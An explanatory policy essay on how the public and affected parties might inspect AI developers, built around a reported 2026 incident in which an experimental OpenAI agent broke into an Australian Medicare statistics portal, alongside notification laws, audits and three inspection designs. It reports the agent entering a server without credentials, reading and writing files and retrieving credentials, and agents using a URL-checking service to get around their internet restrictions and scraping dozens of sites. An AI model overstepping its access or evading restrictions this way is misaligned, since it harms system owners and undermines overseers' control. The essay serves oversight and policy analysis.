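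Choosing a representative for the public is also harder than choosing one for workers. A Swedish regional representative can enter a workplace only if her union has a member there, so it is clear whom she represents. The public has no membership list, and its interests conflict. A novelist may want a chatbot to refuse fewer requests, while the parent of a teenager may want it to refuse more. Consumer organisations are probably the closest substitute for a union. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020, governments designate non-profit bodies that can sue companies on consumers' behalf. Consumers don't elect these bodies, but designation makes it clear who may act and lets the state reject a group controlled by a rival company.

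The biggest difference for detection is that many AI risks are invisible to the people exposed to them. The picker can feel that her pace is too fast, but nobody can feel that a model has learned enough chemistry to help a poisoner, or that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, is exceeding its limits in a distant data centre. Users do see some harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, and they could pool their conversations as the Uber drivers pooled their trip records. Being present therefore still gives them an advantage in detecting harms that show up in ordinary use, but not risks that are still inside the company.

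The people present for those risks are the developer's own staff. They can recognise a fault that an outsider would miss, and like safety representatives they may fear for their jobs if they report it. But they may own shares in the company, and the public didn't choose them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, protects some of these employees if they blow the whistle.

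A legislature could give the public's representatives access to a developer's records, but getting a problem fixed would still depend on a regulator. The British research for HSE found that worker representation needs effective outside inspection, and few countries have inspectors for AI developers.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to the company statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to use published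 statistics, but when it had trouble finding them, it looked for another way to access the data.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament. The dates are Australian:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent makes the portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or password |
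| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing "billions" of training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's security team reads the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have learned of the breach by now, nine days after the email |

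Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach two days later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that he called it "unacceptable" and criticised the delay and the use of a general mailbox. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

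The practical harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records. But the agent had read internal files and written new ones, and anyone else could have found the flaw it used before the agency learned of it.

OpenAI's first account was also wrong or incomplete. Its email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. The statement that Gibson reproduces, published less than three weeks later, lists credentials among what the model retrieved.

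### Whether inspection or notification would have helped

Services Australia was an affected party with far more resources than a warehouse picker. The break-in happened on its own server, and it had a round-the-clock security centre, yet it learned of the breach from an OpenAI email. Before then, it had no reason to ask OpenAI for anything, so a right that depends on suspicion, like the one in New South Wales, would have gone unused.

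Under a routine right of inspection, like the British one, an inspector could have visited OpenAI in July without any grounds for suspicion. She would have had to find the breach among billions of runs. Suppose there were two billion runs and 200 of them involved a break-in. If she read 10,000 at random, she would have about a one in a thousand chance of seeing a break-in. Software could search all of them, but if it wrongly flagged one run in 10,000, it would produce 200,000 false alarms. OpenAI's own staff found the Medicare breach only in a review prompted by a serious incident in July, the attack on Hugging Face.

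Inspection would have been more useful after the email. Services Australia could have checked for itself whether the agent had taken credentials if it had a right to see everything the agent had done on its server. However, OpenAI had already offered a briefing and "supporting evidence", and the agency took 12 days to get in touch. A legal right would have mattered more if OpenAI had refused to share evidence.

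A duty to notify would have helped sooner, but it would have shortened only part of the delay. About 54 days passed between the breach and the date by which OpenAI had recorded it, and another 29 before it sent the email. If OpenAI had been required to tell the agency within 72 hours of recording the breach, the email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. A 15-day limit would have saved 14 days. Neither limit could have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI couldn't report the breach before noticing it.

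Outside researchers could detect some of the agents' activity from public records. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied records from a service that checks web addresses for security threats. Agents had been using the service to get around restrictions on their internet access. The researchers found three attempted hacks, including one on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. They linked that attempt and one other to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. They also traced similar activity back to at least 6 March, two months before the earliest incident then known.

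None of the three attempts appears to have succeeded, and none was the Medicare breach. The researchers warn that the public records are incomplete. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), by largely the same team, described failed attempts on the US Department of Education and Canada's national archives. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, began its own investigation and within days found that agents had taken data, most of it public, from 55 websites.

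So people outside a developer can recognise this kind of misbehaviour, at least when it leaves public traces, though those who did were specialists rather than the owners of the websites the agents had targeted. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, raises the possibility that OpenAI didn't know how far the activity went. If so, the most useful power would be to make the company search its records again once outsiders had found a lead.

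### Reporting laws

Australia's government responded with a review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. One recommendation is to "consider" requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a time limit. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. The government also plans to set up an AI safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026), and to introduce legislation in 2027.

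Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists six obligations that the government is considering for AI companies, including notifying it rapidly of incidents and allowing independent evaluation of their models. None would let an affected agency or member of the public inspect anything. The review also suggests legal protection for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. This could encourage earlier reports, since a company that expects punishment has a reason not to search thoroughly for problems.

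American states have gone further. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Act applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

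California's SB 53, on which New York modelled its own law, would probably not have covered the Medicare breach. Its definition of a critical safety incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, although it also includes some cases where a model deceives its developer. Reports go to the state's emergency services office, so even a reportable incident wouldn't necessarily reach an agency in Canberra. Members of the public can also report incidents to that office, but the law gives them no way to make it inspect the developer.

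A better rule for affected parties would require a developer whose agent entered a system without permission to tell the system's owner, whether or not anyone was hurt. The developer would also have to give the owner the record of what the agent did there, so the owner wouldn't have to rely on a summary like OpenAI's first email.

### Audits by outsiders

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can look for problems that the company hasn't found, but a yearly audit that finished in May would not have caught a breach in June until the following year, and then only if the auditor looked at the right training runs.

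The argument for outside auditors is older than these laws. In 2022, Raji and colleagues proposed a national system for reporting AI incidents, which would help auditors decide where to look, and an oversight board to accredit the auditors. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors could miss serious problems if they can only send a model questions and read its answers. It says they also need access to the model's internal workings and to the developer's documents, data and test results.

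Goyal and colleagues have since found in simulations that, for some questions, more queries helped more than access to the model's internals, which complicates this argument. But the Medicare case supports Casper and colleagues on documents and records. The evidence of the breach was in OpenAI's logs, and nobody could have found it by questioning ChatGPT, because the model responsible was never public.

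More recent proposals are meant to make outside scrutiny routine. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers accept standardised reports of flaws from outsiders and promise not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith. It also proposes a centre that would pass each report to every developer it concerns. These measures would suit users who notice something wrong, but they wouldn't give outsiders access to a company's files. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on those files and proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems up to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

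The deepest recent example came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about 15 interviews, saw internal data on computing power and staffing, and took no payment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, rested on six days' work by three people at OpenAI. The Anthropic project took seven or eight times as many working days of labour.

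In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. But METR also reported that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was cutting confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

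Anthropic's explanation may well be true, but readers have to trust METR about much of the reasoning. METR has some credibility because it was willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider who had seen only the published report would have found it much harder to make that criticism.

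But METR was there because Anthropic agreed to it. An evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to avoid offending the company that invites it, and a company with more to hide can choose not to invite anyone. Under a legal requirement like the one in Illinois, the company can't avoid an audit altogether, but affected people still have no say in what the auditor examines.

### Three designs for affected parties

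Affected parties could inspect a developer themselves, make a regulator do it, or accompany an auditor who is already going.

| Design | Who could hold the right | What would start an inspection | What it could have done in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent inspection** | An organisation that a model has directly affected, or a designated consumer body | Notice of an incident, or a fixed schedule | Let the agency check the agent's logs after the email, but probably not find the breach before it |
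| **Triggering an official inspection** | Consumer bodies, unions and affected organisations, using leads from researchers | A complaint with evidence, which the regulator must answer | Made OpenAI search for related activity once outsiders had found traces, if Australia had had such a regulator |
| **Accompanying the auditor** | A vetted person whom a consumer body nominates | The auditor's schedule | Very little, unless an audit happened to cover those training runs |

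An independent right raises the most serious security problem, because a frontier developer's files may include the model itself, which a criminal or a foreign government could misuse. Each additional visitor could leak it. Secure access would reduce this risk but not remove it. It is also hard to justify giving such power to a consumer body that the public did not choose.

The right could avoid most of these problems by covering only records about the organisation that holds the right. Services Australia would see every command that the agent sent to its server, but not the model or another agency's records. The Uber drivers' data requests worked in much the same way. The agency would be acting for itself, so nobody would have to settle whom it represents. But this narrower right would do nothing about risks that haven't yet harmed anyone, which are the risks that worry many people most.

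A right to trigger an official inspection could cover those risks, but a regulator might ignore the complaints or receive too many to handle. Australia would also have had trouble compelling a company based in California to open its files. Britain's consumer law partly addresses the problem of handling complaints. Designated consumer bodies can make a "super-complaint" to the competition regulator, which must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. Limiting who can complain keeps the number manageable, and the deadline makes complaints harder to ignore. But 90 days is longer than the whole delay in the Medicare case, so an urgent complaint would need a faster answer.

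The EU already has part of this design. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous general-purpose model, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. The Office can then demand documents or evaluate the model. Letting consumer bodies and unions start this process too would be a fairly small change. It would also fit the workplace evidence better than the other two designs, because the clearest effect of American unions was to bring in inspectors through complaints.

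The right to accompany an auditor is the easiest to grant, since the auditor already has access. Developers could fairly object that a companion without technical training would contribute little and might make a weak audit look more independent than it was. But even without checking the technical work, she could ask questions that the company and its auditor hadn't agreed on beforehand. She could also read the redacted passages and tell the public whether they concealed a danger or only a commercial secret.

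That argument is plausible, but the American study of close union elections couldn't establish that a workers' representative helps an inspector find more. Illinois could test the idea fairly cheaply by letting a consumer body send a representative to a random half of the state's first audits in 2028, then comparing what auditors report with and without one.
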